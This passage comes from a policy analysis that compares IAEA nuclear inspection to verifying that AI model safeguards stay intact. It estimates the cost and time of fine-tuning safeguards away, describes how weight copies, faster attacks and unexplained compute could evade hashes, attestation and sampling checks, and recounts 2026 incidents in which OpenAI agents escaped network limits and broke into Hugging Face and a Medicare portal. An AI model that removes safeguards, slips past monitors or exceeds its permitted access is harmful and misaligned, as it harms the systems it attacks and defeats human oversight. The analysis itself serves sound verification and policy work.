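3. Eight chips that share the work perfectly need about an hour.

O'Brien and colleagues provide two checks. When training their models, they measured about 5.6 × 10^14 operations a second on each chip, but their method needed 8.3 operations per weight and token instead of six. These differences almost cancel out, and the answer is still just under nine hours. They also report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. If each run took that long, it used 34 chip-hours, about four times the ideal figure. (If the 17 hours covers all four of their runs, each used about 8.5 chip-hours, very close to the ideal.)

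The cost is small on either reading. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open models, puts the cost of a comparable chip at $2 an hour. At that rate, nine chip-hours cost about $18 and 34 cost $68.

The ideal calculation gives nine hours for an attack that failed, so that figure should not go into a table as the removal time for a filtered model. For protections that fail within several hundred steps, the same calculation gives much shorter times. Five hundred steps of the size O'Brien and colleagues used come to about 15 million tokens, or 26 minutes on one chip. Rosati and colleagues used a smaller run of 293 updates. If a question averages 200 tokens, that run took less than a minute of ideal chip time, and loading the model would probably have taken longer than training it.

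The largest open-weight models have far more weights, but many of these models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. The table includes a hypothetical large model of 2026 that has a trillion weights and uses 40 billion of them for each token. Storing a trillion weights at two bytes each would fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training needs several times more memory, so the table assumes 256 chips. The last row shows the same model if it used every weight for every token, which sets a cautious upper limit.

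| Case | Operations | Chip-hours | Chips | Ideal time | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion weights, 15 million tokens | 6.2 × 10^17 | 0.4 | 1 | 26 minutes | $1 |
| 6.9 billion weights, 300 million tokens | 1.2 × 10^19 | 8.6 | 8 | 1.1 hours | $17 |
| 1 trillion weights, 40 billion used per token, 300 million tokens | 7.2 × 10^19 | 50 | 256 | 12 minutes | $100 |
| 1 trillion weights, all used, 300 million tokens | 1.8 × 10^21 | 1,250 | 256 | 4.9 hours | $2,500 |

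The calculation assumes that the chips divide the work perfectly, without idle time. It leaves out the time needed to load the model, recover from faults and check the result, all of which can be substantial. The *Olmo 3* team lost at least a day of a five-day training run to instability, and a different stage of fine-tuning that should have taken about 18 hours took several days. The calculation also assumes that a large model needs as many tokens as a small one. It might need fewer because it has already learned more, but none of these experiments settles the question.

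These simplifications could easily make the ideal times wrong by a factor of ten. Even ten times the longest time in the table is only about two days, well below the IAEA's shortest conversion time of 7–10 days. A leading developer trains its models on tens of thousands of chips, so it could spare 256 without much disruption.

### Getting past safeguards without changing the weights

Published figures in hours exist for some commercial systems, but they measure the time it takes to find prompts that get past the safeguards, not the time it takes to remove them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. On the earlier system, an expert took about 10 minutes to find an attack that worked on a wide range of requests about biological misuse,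 because a publicly known weakness was enough. On the later one, the expert had to develop a new attack, which took more than seven hours.

This 40-fold increase shows that developers can make their systems much harder to trick. But both figures measure how long a person searched for a prompt that works, which the IAEA's approach would treat as preparation. Once someone has found one, they can reuse it in seconds until the developer notices and blocks it. Neither figure is a safeguard-removal time, because the weights didn't change, and an inspector who checked them afterwards would find nothing wrong.

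The improvement also depended partly on extra monitoring around the model, which anyone with the weights can turn off. AISI reports that it has seen less progress in defending open-weight models. If an inspectorate used the seven-hour figure for a developer that has the model's weights, it would be measuring a barrier the developer doesn't face.

Safeguards have improved unevenly among closed systems as well. Simple, widely available techniques bypassed the safeguards of some recent systems, and the same system's safeguards were often easier to bypass on subjects other than biology. AISI also cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the test does not check whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

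### Data and expertise

Since the computing is so cheap, another input may take longer to obtain, and O'Brien and colleagues think it could be data. The creators of the biology questions and related materials reported spending more than $200,000 on them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a good set of training text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. That sum is hundreds of times the cost of the chips in their own attack. Truly dangerous text might be even harder to put together. They add that nobody yet understands well how effort spent on data affects an attack's success.

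The amount of data needed to remove a safeguard depends on the type of safeguard. A model trained to refuse still contains the knowledge, so an attacker only has to train it to stop refusing, and 64 examples were enough for the large models that Hossain and colleagues tested. A model whose training data was filtered has to be taught the missing subject, which takes much more text. Filtering may therefore lengthen removal time mainly because the attacker has to collect that text, and less because training takes longer.

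Filtering the training data would slow down a stranger who had downloaded the model far more than the company that made it, because the company first has to find the documents it wants to leave out. The stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 8% of roughly 410 million documents from the main stage of training, or some 35 million. Most were probably harmless, because the team chose to remove too much rather than too little, but it still decided not to publish its filtered data. Unless a developer under inspection had destroyed the documents it removed, it would already have much of what it needed to reverse the filtering. A government could also ask its own biologists to write replacement material.

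Expertise affects who can attempt an attack more than how long the attack takes. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to find a prompt like its expert's. Fine-tuning also takes skill, but a developer's staff do it every day. They could collect the data and choose the settings months before modifying the inspected model, just as a state can cast dummy weapon parts before it diverts any plutonium. If a standard left out preparation, as the IAEA does, a developer's removal time would include only the training run and checking that it had worked.

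## Why a clock of hours cannot set an inspection schedule

The longest attack on a filtered model would take one chip about nine hours. That attack failed, so breaking a filtered model may take longer, but breaking a model that developers have only trained to refuse takes far less time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting open-weight models, cites AISI's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove safeguards within minutes. Nine hours is therefore a lenient figure for testing a schedule.

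If governments also respond the instant they learn of a violation, R is zero and the response window w is the full nine hours. A 95% chance of detection then requires random checks at a rate of about 3/w, or one every three hours (some 2,900 a year). Gan's threshold for deterrence, ξ/w with ξ = 0.383, requires about one a day. The daily figure is less certain because Gan chose his payoffs to illustrate a pause in AI development, and a state might value a model without safeguards quite differently.

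An actor with more chips can finish sooner. The table shows how the schedule changes with eight chips, and with governments that take some time to respond.

| Removal time | Response time | Window | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours (one chip) | None | 9 hours | Every 3 hours (2,900 a year) | Every 23.5 hours (370 a year) |
| 9 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours | Every hour (8,800 a year) | Every 8 hours (1,100 a year) |
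| 1.1 hours (eight chips) | None | 1.1 hours | Every 22 minutes (24,000 a year) | Every 3 hours (3,100 a year) |
| 9 hours | 1 day | None | No schedule works | No schedule works |
| 2 days | 1 day | 1 day | Every 8 hours (1,100 a year) | Every 2.6 days (140 a year) |

The last row uses two days, about ten times the longest ideal time calculated earlier for a model with a trillion weights, to allow for error in the estimates. Even with that allowance and governments that respond within a day, inspectors would have to check three times a day.

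Inspectors who visited a single model 2,900 times a year would use 58 times the person-days that the IAEA may spend at a sealed plutonium store. Software could compare two files every three hours at little cost, though, so response time is a bigger problem than the number of checks. If the response takes longer than nine hours, even checking every minute would not leave enough time to respond.

### How long detection and response took in 2026

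Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long D and R last in practice. Both involved agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves, at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI was running the agents internally without the protections it puts on its public products, and they got past limits on which computers they could reach. Neither incident was a case of safeguard removal, but somebody still had to notice that a model had done something forbidden, work out what had happened and stop it, as an inspectorate would have to.

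In the first incident, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged other actions the agents had directed at OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July investigators connected those actions to the break-in. They had found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files, and when they warned the company, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

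The detection delay was therefore nine days from the start of the break-in, or 24 times the nine-hour window. OpenAI began containing the problem within hours of the finding, but it did not shut down the family of models mainly responsible until 23 July, and on 29 July staff stopped one more version they had missed. Measured to these shutdowns, R was between three and nine days.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool had given an earlier warning when it flagged agents probing the research network. Staff traced the activity to the same cybersecurity test but advised that nobody needed to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the compromised software offline, closed the gaps it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another route to the internet. An estimate of R has to include the time people take to decide that a finding calls for action, and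 the time to try again if the first action fails.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the second incident from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On 18 June, US time, an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after reviewing billions of past runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. The agency didn't read the email for almost 36 hours, about four times the nine-hour window, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office first heard of the intrusion nine days after the email arrived.

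Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the agency's own systems had missed the break-in.

An inspectorate with sensors already in place might well do better than this, since neither company nor government had prepared for such an event. But safeguard removal would be harder to detect in other ways. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, but a developer that fine-tunes a copy on its own chips has no victim to raise the alarm. OpenAI also investigated its own models and published the results, which a government breaking a treaty would not do. Even if detection were 24 times faster than in the Hugging Face case, it would still take nine hours, which would leave no time for a response.

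### A copied model leaves no gap

The schedule above assumes that every check finds an ongoing violation. For a copied model, the chance p that a check finds the violation is close to zero. An operator can copy the weights to machines the inspectors don't know about and fine-tune the copy there. The inspected file doesn't change, so it passes every check. If p is zero, the chance of detection, 1 − e^(−pmw), is zero for any values of m and w, even with 2,900 checks a year.

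A copied model is more like a secret nuclear plant than stolen plutonium, because copying a model doesn't leave a gap in the stock as stealing plutonium does. Baker writes that every weapons programme the IAEA's early inspections missed ended or came to light before it produced a weapon, and intelligence agencies use spies and satellites to help find secret plants. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive, so a satellite could not spot a copy.

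The operator may also have made its copy before the agreement took effect. Iran's advanced centrifuges raised a similar problem, because nobody established how many Iran had made before monitoring began. But a stored copy of a model needs only some chips to be useful, while centrifuges need a building and a supply of uranium.

An altered model can also be copied, whereas a state must still convert its own plutonium even if another state has learned to do it faster. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a well-equipped team can strip the safeguards from a published model and release the altered version for ordinary users to download. For those users, the removal time is just the download time. Nobody can recall released weights, so a response that depended on withdrawing every copy would never be complete.

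### Few chips, and an estimate that can only fall

Inspectors could estimate Iran's breakout time because enriching uranium takes thousands of centrifuges, which they could count. Removing a model's safeguards takes so few chips that a count could easily miss them. If a developer has 100,000 chips and the inspectors' count is accurate to 1%, it could be off by 1,000 chips, nearly four times the 256 assumed earlier for a model with a trillion weights.

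Baker is fairly optimistic about verifying agreements on AI, but his argument covers only development that relies on thousands of specialised chips. Klyman and Piliero similarly think governments can control who builds advanced models by controlling advanced chips, but that once a model exists, it will be "next to impossible" to prevent its misuse.

The estimate is also unstable because someone may find a faster attack than the one measured. If somebody sped up the nine-hour attack by a factor of eleven, as Rosati and colleagues did with an attack on a small language model, removal would take 49 minutes. Inspectors who kept checking every three hours would believe they had a 95% chance of detecting a violation in time, but the actual chance would be 24%.

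Inspectors might not learn that an attack on a model has become faster. As long as they could weigh Iran's enriched uranium and count its centrifuges, they could follow the fall in its breakout time. But a developer that finds a faster attack doesn't have to tell anyone, and could test it on a private copy of the model. The attack could also come from work on a different model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones.

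Published tests may make safeguards look stronger than they are. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) observes that researchers who train models to resist tampering have each tested them against only a narrow class of attacks. If a safeguard took a long time to remove in such a test, the reason may be that the testers tried the attacks the developer had prepared for.

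### The missing threshold and the innocent changes

The IAEA uses the significant quantity to set how large a loss of nuclear material its inspectors must be able to detect. AI models have no equivalent amount, because half a file of weights will not run and one complete copy can serve any number of people.

A threshold for AI would have to describe what the model can do. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. It proposes weighing where people use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do and how well society could withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one country but not in another, or become acceptable when a country improves its defences. That may be a sensible way to decide on a release, but it would be an awkward basis for inspections, because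 a new public health programme could change the schedule even if the model stayed the same.

Legitimate updates would also cause false alarms. Suppose a developer changes its model every week and, once in ten years, uses a change to remove the safeguards. Inspectors who compared files would get about 520 false alarms for every real one. To tell them apart, they would have to test the model's behaviour after each change, and if a test took a working day, it would use up most of the nine hours.

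A failed test would not settle the matter either, because harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards. An operator accused of cheating could plausibly say it had made a mistake without noticing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that standard evaluations often miss such accidental damage. Inspectors would then have to judge the operator's intentions, which takes longer than comparing files.

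### Which of the Iran deal's levers would work

If the clock is too short, negotiators can try to lengthen it, as they did in the Iran nuclear deal by limiting Iran's centrifuges, uranium stockpile and enrichment level.

For AI, the counterpart of a limit on centrifuges is a limit on chips. The highest estimate in the earlier table for removing the safeguards from a model with a trillion weights was 1,250 chip-hours. To make that work take a year, an agreement would have to limit the developer to one-seventh of a chip. If the estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the limit rises to about one and a half chips, but the model needs 25 just to fit in memory. A limit strict enough to slow the removal of safeguards that much would therefore stop the developer from running the model at all. Iran's limit, by contrast, left it with thousands of working centrifuges.

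Reducing the stock doesn't work much better. Iran could ship uranium abroad, and inspectors could weigh what was left. A developer that deleted all but one copy of the weights could still start from that copy, and inspectors couldn't be sure there were no others. An agreement might instead require the developer to destroy the documents it had filtered out, so that it would have to collect such text again before an attack. But inspectors would have the same trouble confirming this, because documents are as easy to copy as weights.

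Enrichment level has the closest counterpart, which is how much dangerous knowledge the model contains. Filtering training data is meant to keep a model well short of dangerous competence, much as the 3.67% cap kept Iran's uranium well short of weapon-grade. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* counts filtering among the most durable defences now available, on the grounds that a later user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. Rosati and colleagues dispute that reasoning, but their experiments do not show how much delay filtering provides in large models.

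Even if filtering works, inspectors have no instrument that measures a model's knowledge as they measure uranium enrichment. Enrichment lies on a single scale, with weapon-grade near the top. Klyman and Piliero point out that a system which helps scientists develop new drugs could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins, so a cap on knowledge would also prevent some legitimate uses. Negotiators might accept that loss for a few subjects. They would then be deciding which models a developer may hold, much as Wohlstetter wanted to restrict access to plutonium, and they would still not know how often to inspect.

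### The longer path to harm

The best argument for keeping periodic inspections is that the clock should keep running after the safeguards fail, until the altered model contributes to harm. Somebody first has to ask it for help, understand the answers and act on them, which could take months for some kinds of harm. If the whole path takes six months and governments need one month to respond, inspectors have five months to detect the alteration. With visits at random times, they would need only about seven a year for a 95% chance of detecting it in time.

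Nuclear practice somewhat supports this argument, because under the state-level concept the IAEA can still catch a later step after missing the first. But analysts ended the breakout calculation at enriched gas partly because they expected Iran to do the remaining work in secret, and someone with an altered model can also work in secret.

**Biological misuse** fits the argument best. Making a biological weapon requires materials, equipment and laboratory work as well as advice. This could plausibly take months, although the time would vary with the weapon and the people. There is no agreed figure like the IAEA's for plutonium. Other defences could also stop an attempt before it succeeds. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of mandatory checks by companies that supply DNA, which could catch a dangerous order whichever model had given the advice.

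However, the IAEA assumes that a violator does everything it can in advance, and a state could likewise equip its laboratory and train its staff before it touched the model. Only the work that depended on the model's answers would then remain. The path would still take more than nine hours, but perhaps much less time than starting from nothing.

The length of the window also depends on what the response is meant to achieve. If governments plan to shut down the altered model, they must do so before it has given its advice, which could be within hours of the removal, because the user can keep the answers after the shutdown. They may have months if they plan to find and close the laboratory instead, but a check on the weights doesn't reveal where the laboratory is or, for a published model, who is using the altered copy.

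A periodic check could still alert investigators to look for a laboratory if the developer altered the declared file and left it in place. A careful violator would alter a copy instead, and that copy would be no easier to find after months of laboratory work.

**Cyber misuse** is a harder test for the argument, because the later steps can also take hours. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Willison (2026), reconstructs the Hugging Face break-in from a conference talk by OpenAI. Once the agents could run code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator control of several of its computer clusters. Adding the nine hours for removal gives a path of 22 hours. Even with an instant response, a 95% chance of detection would require a check about every seven hours, or some 1,200 a year. If the response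 took three days, as long as OpenAI took to shut down most of the models, it would outlast the whole path, and no schedule of checks would be frequent enough.

The 13 hours leave out the earlier stages of the attack. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and took their last known action against Hugging Face about five days later, on 13 July. Investigators traced the attack on 20 July, twelve days after it began. One attack is weak evidence of how long others would take, and a better-defended target might hold out longer. But an attacker could also study the target before removing any safeguards, which would leave inspectors less time to act.

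The longer path therefore makes a slow schedule plausible for some biological misuse, if the violator has prepared little and alters the file that inspectors check. It does not make one plausible for attacks like the one on Hugging Face. The same altered model might help with both kinds of misuse, and an inspector who found it could not tell which one its operator intended. An agreement covering both would have to use the shorter clock.

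### Ranking models and setting priorities

Removal time is more useful for comparing models than for setting inspection dates. If testers use the same attacks, hardware and pass mark on two models, and one model's safeguards take a hundred times longer to remove, that is a reason to prefer them, even though neither figure predicts what a determined state could do. The comparison has to include attacks that rewrite the weights first, because Rosati and colleagues reversed the order of the filtered and unfiltered models through rewriting alone.

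Developers can also use such tests before they publish a model. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the risk that remains after release depends largely on whether the model's safety training survives further training. If it doesn't, the developer can give access to vetted researchers or run the model on its own machines instead of publishing the weights. The framework's example is GLM-5.3, from Z.AI, one of the two organisations that wrote the framework. Security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the weights last. Removal time could help developers decide whether to publish a model's weights.

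An inspectorate could use removal time to decide which models to watch most closely, much as the IAEA uses conversion time to prioritize separated plutonium over natural uranium. It would also need to know how much dangerous capability the safeguards suppress. The framework recommends that developers estimate this by comparing a model's dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards, and it cites evidence that the gap widens as models get larger.

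A small model that contains no dangerous knowledge needs little attention even if its safeguards can be removed in ten minutes, while a very capable one may need close attention even if removal takes a week. If a model has a wide gap and its safeguards can be removed in hours, inspectors should assume that anyone with the weights can use it without safeguards, and prioritize finding out who has them.

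## Continuous monitoring and retesting after changes

Where periodic visits would be too slow, the IAEA uses inspections that the operator can't predict and equipment that records what happens between visits. The table draws mainly on the IAEA's 2022 glossary.

| Tool | What it detects | How soon inspectors can know |
|---|---|---|
| Passive seal (no electronics) | Someone has opened a container or door | When they next examine the seal |
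| Active seal (battery-powered) | Each opening and closing | Almost at once if it reports remotely, otherwise at the next visit |
| Camera | Movement of containers and equipment | When someone reviews the images, which some systems send to the IAEA |
| Unattended radiation monitor | Nuclear material passing a point, such as used fuel leaving a reactor | When someone reviews the data, which some systems send to the IAEA |
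| Unannounced inspection | Undeclared activity under way on the day | On arrival, or weeks later if it takes a laboratory sample to show it |
| Continuous inspection | Irregularities in key operations and flows of material | While the operation is going on |
| Online enrichment monitor | Uranium enriched beyond the declared level | In real time |

Unannounced inspections matter because operators normally get at least 24 hours' notice of a routine visit at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. At some fuel fabrication plants, the operator files its operating data in near real time, and inspectors arrive on random dates to check it. Because the data is already filed, the operator can't adjust it when it hears that inspectors are coming.

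Reprocessing plants handle so much plutonium that the IAEA may inspect them continuously. According to PNNL, an American government laboratory, the United States organised a research programme to help the agency do this at Japan's Tokai plant, which opened in 1978. The programme recommended near-real-time accounting and instruments that track the solutions in the plant's tanks. Both let inspectors detect a loss sooner, but measurement errors can still hide a small one.

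The IAEA installed an online enrichment monitor at Iran's Natanz plant before the 2015 deal took effect. A gamma-ray detector measures the uranium-235 in a pipe, pressure and temperature sensors show the total uranium in it, and a computer calculates the enrichment level from the two. Laboratory analysis had taken three weeks or longer, mostly because the IAEA had to ship samples to Austria. By the ideal calculation given earlier, Iran could have turned 300 kg of 20% enriched stock into a bomb's worth in 17 days, so the laboratory result might have arrived after Iran had finished, whereas the monitor would have shown the rise in enrichment the same day.

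The IAEA still sent inspectors even with this equipment in place. The European Leadership Network, a security research group, counts 432 IAEA inspections in Iran in 2019, more than in any earlier year. An alarm alone doesn't prove that material is missing, because staff may break a seal by accident or in an emergency. Inspectors then have to measure the material to find out.

Monitoring also depends on the host's consent. In November 2025, the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors were back at many of the Iranian facilities unaffected by the June attacks, but that full inspection had not resumed. The IAEA (2026) says that, to restart its work, it asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and updated design information for the damaged plants. After a gap in the record, inspectors need a new baseline before their instruments are of much use.

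### A fingerprint of the approved weights

The simplest AI counterpart of a seal is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Inspectors calculate the hash of the model they evaluated, record it, and recalculate it later. Each calculation takes about 17 minutes for a two-terabyte file on a machine that reads two gigabytes a second.

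Matching hashes prove that the two files are identical. Comparing hashes would expose even the kind of rewriting that Rosati and colleagues used, which leaves a model's answers unchanged but makes its safeguards easier to remove. Hashing uses ordinary software that needs no further development.

A match does not show that this file is the one being used to answer users, or that the filters around it are switched on. A harmless change can also cause a mismatch. For example, operators often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, so inspectors would have to evaluate and record each stored form separately.

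### Attestation by the hardware

Inspectors could use attestation to find out which weights a machine is running. A protected part of the chip hashes the code and weights the chip loads, then signs the hash with a private key that should never leave the hardware. Inspectors check the signature and compare the hash with the approved one.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested running a model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of a processor, during both evaluation and everyday use. Attestations from the environment would show whether the model in use was the one that had been evaluated. NVIDIA already sells chips with this feature, and they expected minimal versions of the method to be available soon. But they doubted existing chips were secure enough against a well-resourced state.

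That doubt is serious, because the party under inspection has the chips in its own buildings and can spend months trying to extract a key. With the key, it could sign a false statement about any model. A valid attestation is therefore reliable only if the key is still secret, and even then it proves only that the chips taking part loaded the approved weights.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

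If the operator records requests and answers, inspectors can also rerun a random sample of the requests on the approved weights. If the new answers differ from the recorded ones, the operator may have used another model.

But honest reruns differ too. *DiFR* (2025), which proposes one such check, cites a test in which a model gave 80 different answers to the same request in 1,000 runs, even though the software was always supposed to pick the most likely next word. The answers varied because computers round numbers as they add them. If a computer keeps three significant figures, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and so does adding another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Chips add millions of numbers in an order that varies with the circumstances, and the tiny differences that result can change the next word.

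One solution is to accept answers that are close enough. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* to detect a compromised server that smuggles out a model's weights by hiding them in its answers. They give the false alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. In a million checks, that would mean up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

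The other solution is to make the rerun exact. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs matched to the last bit when five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the weights, in the form in which the operator runs them
- the way the operator splits the model across chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests that the chips process together

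Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number per step. The exceptions came from a few software routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on ordinary processors, so inspectors wouldn't need the same hardware as the operator.

Suppose a fraction q of the recorded answers is false. The chance that k random samples include at least one of them is

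1 − (1 − q)^k.

If one answer in 1,000 is false, sampling 3,200 answers gives a 96% chance of finding a false one, however many answers the operator produces. Cankaya calculates that recomputing 3,200 typical exchanges a day would need about three server processors. He expects imitating the chips to multiply this by at least ten, and a tenfold increase would still require only about 30 processors.

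This kind of sampling is good at catching an operator that cheats regularly, but it can easily miss one that cheats rarely. If only one answer in a million comes from an altered model, the same 3,200 samples have a 0.3% chance of including such an answer. Rare cheating could still be dangerous, because someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need very few answers.

A match also doesn't always prove that the approved model wrote the text. Some methods compare only the model's internal values, and Rinberg and colleagues point out that a dishonest operator could write any text, run the approved model over it and record the matching values. Cheating is much harder if the operator has to use an agreed random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, because the text must then match too. The operator should also file a hash of each answer before it learns which ones the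 inspectors will pick, just as the fuel plants file their data in advance.

Exact recomputation works in research settings for models answering requests on NVIDIA chips. Cankaya did not test other makers' chips or model training. The method also misses every answer the operator leaves out of the record.

### Accounts of chip use

The previous three checks are meant to detect an altered model in use. Inspectors could instead look for the fine-tuning that alters it. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and inspectors rerun some of the declared jobs. If the jobs are genuine, the data centre can argue that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

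*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) offers a way to check the entries for fine-tuning. The company divides a job into blocks and records hashes of the data at each block's boundaries. A customer can then rerun any block inside secure hardware and check whether the result matches, within a tolerance for rounding. Several machines can share the work because each block can be checked separately. The scheme is meant to show customers that they got the fine-tuning they paid for, but inspectors could also use it to confirm that a declared job was what the operator claimed.

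Compute accounting is much better at detecting large training runs than at detecting safeguard removal. A developer with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If its records account for 99.9% of them, 2,400 chip-hours a day remain unexplained. That is almost twice the highest earlier estimate for removing safeguards from a model with a trillion weights (1,250 chip-hours) and 48 times the lower estimate (50 chip-hours). Even records this complete, which would be very hard to achieve, would leave enough unexplained compute to remove the safeguards every day.

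The other methods for watching chips have the same limitation. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest estimating a data centre's work from its electricity use, but concede that such measurements may reveal only large violations. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the data that can pass between groups of chips, so that the groups can run models for users but cannot be combined for a large training run. Their example group has 128 chips with fast connections to one another, more than enough to fine-tune a small model.

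### A copy on undeclared chips

A developer that copies the weights to undeclared machines can still pass all four checks. The approved file has the right hash, the declared chips produce accurate attestations, the recorded answers match, and the register is complete. Inspectors also need a way to prevent or detect such copies.

Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside one data centre with strong security and closely monitoring the building. To be fully effective, the monitoring would have to start before training finished, since a copy made before it began would already be outside. Checking the model's answers would also help. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that, with their method of checking, smuggling a one-terabyte model out through its answers would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

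But they assume that the company wants to protect its weights from a thief. Under a treaty, the thief may be the company or its government, which can carry the weights out on a hard drive. The IAEA can put radiation detectors at the exits of a nuclear plant, but a hard drive full of weights looks like any other. Inspectors would have to search everyone who left or control every port and drive in the building, and few developers would accept either.

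People may be a better source of information than instruments. At least one person will know if a model has been copied and altered, and Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Wasil and colleagues cite an American scheme that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to. In one case, three informants received $83 million after the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' money. Information from a small, secretive team in a country that punishes informants would be much harder to get and might arrive years late.

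### Testing a model when it changes

Inspectors can at least use hashes and attestation to check whether the approved version of a declared model is still running. If it is, they have no reason to repeat the safety evaluation, but if the developer changes the model, the new version needs an evaluation before anyone uses it. The IAEA treats a sealed store similarly, because an intact seal reduces the need to measure the contents again.

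"Version" has to include more than the weights. *DiFR* describes a fault in the software that runs Anthropic's models that stopped them from choosing the most likely words and went unnoticed for weeks. Changing a filter or setting can also alter what users receive without changing the hash of the weights.

Suppose a developer updates a model every week and runs it on 100 servers. Each server attests hourly to which version of the model it is running, and a full safety evaluation takes three working days. The table counts the two kinds of check separately and leaves out the first evaluation that every model needs.

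| Policy | Identity checks a year | Full evaluations a year |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly updates, evaluation after each change | 876,000 | 52 |
| Monthly updates, evaluation after each change | 876,000 | 12 |
| No updates | 876,000 | None |
| Evaluation every three hours, whether or not anything changed | None | 2,920 |

Computers can easily make 876,000 comparisons. One team could complete the 52 evaluations in 156 working days. The last row uses the three-hour interval calculated earlier from a nine-hour removal time, which would require more three-day evaluations than any inspectorate could carry out. When changes trigger the tests, the number of tests depends on how often the developer updates the model. Removal time affects only how often the servers should attest.

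Even a minor update can make a model unsafe. Hossain and colleagues removed most of the refusals from large models with 64 examples, so a rule that exempted short fine-tuning runs from evaluation would exempt this kind of violation. A developer that wants to avoid evaluating every minor update would be safer combining its updates and releasing them monthly.

Urgent repairs are harder to deal with because, if someone discovers a way round the filters, a three-day wait leaves users exposed. The agreement could let the developer install a fix first and test it afterwards, but a violator could call any change urgent. It could also let the developer return to an older approved version without a test. This is quick and verifiable, though the older version may have the same weakness.

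An unchanged model would also need retesting when researchers publish a new attack, since the earlier evaluation didn't cover it. Two such attacks a year would raise the number of retests for a model updated weekly from 52 to 54 a year. Any agreement should list new attacks as a separate trigger for retesting.

### Secrets, false alarms and trust

A hash reveals almost nothing about the weights. Recomputing answers is far more intrusive, because someone other than the operator has to run the model. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that both sides trust not to leak what it processes, but they call this "a tall order". Cankaya's program may make it easier, since 30 processors fit in a small room that both sides could guard.

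With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator can show that it did a calculation correctly without sharing the model's weights. But for a model the size of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, generating the proof takes hundreds to thousands of seconds for each word or word fragment, according to Rinberg and colleagues. At 100 seconds each, an answer of 600 words or fragments would take nearly 17 hours. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a test that needs much less computation because it checks only randomly chosen paths through the model's calculation. Its guarantee is weaker, since it relies on a substitute model probably failing on some of those paths.

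Baker is fairly relaxed about secrecy, pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. The comparison is reassuring for data centres, whose locations are no more sensitive than that. It is less reassuring for model weights, because copying them would give a rival the model itself, not just knowledge of where it is kept.

Frequent checks also produce more false alarms, even when the error rate is low. If one attestation in 100,000 fails because of a faulty connection or a misconfigured server, 876,000 checks a year will produce about nine false alarms. At one in 1,000, there would be 876. Recalculating the hash would quickly resolve most of them, but an operator could hide a real violation among many apparent faults.

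Each side also has to trust the equipment. Inspectors may suspect that the operator has tampered with the chips, and the operator may suspect that the inspectors' devices are spying on it. The IAEA protects its instruments with seals and encryption and has outside experts check them for weaknesses. Similar precautions are possible for AI, but a flaw inside a chip is harder to find than a scratch in the tamper-indicating paint on an enrichment monitor.

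### The response still takes time

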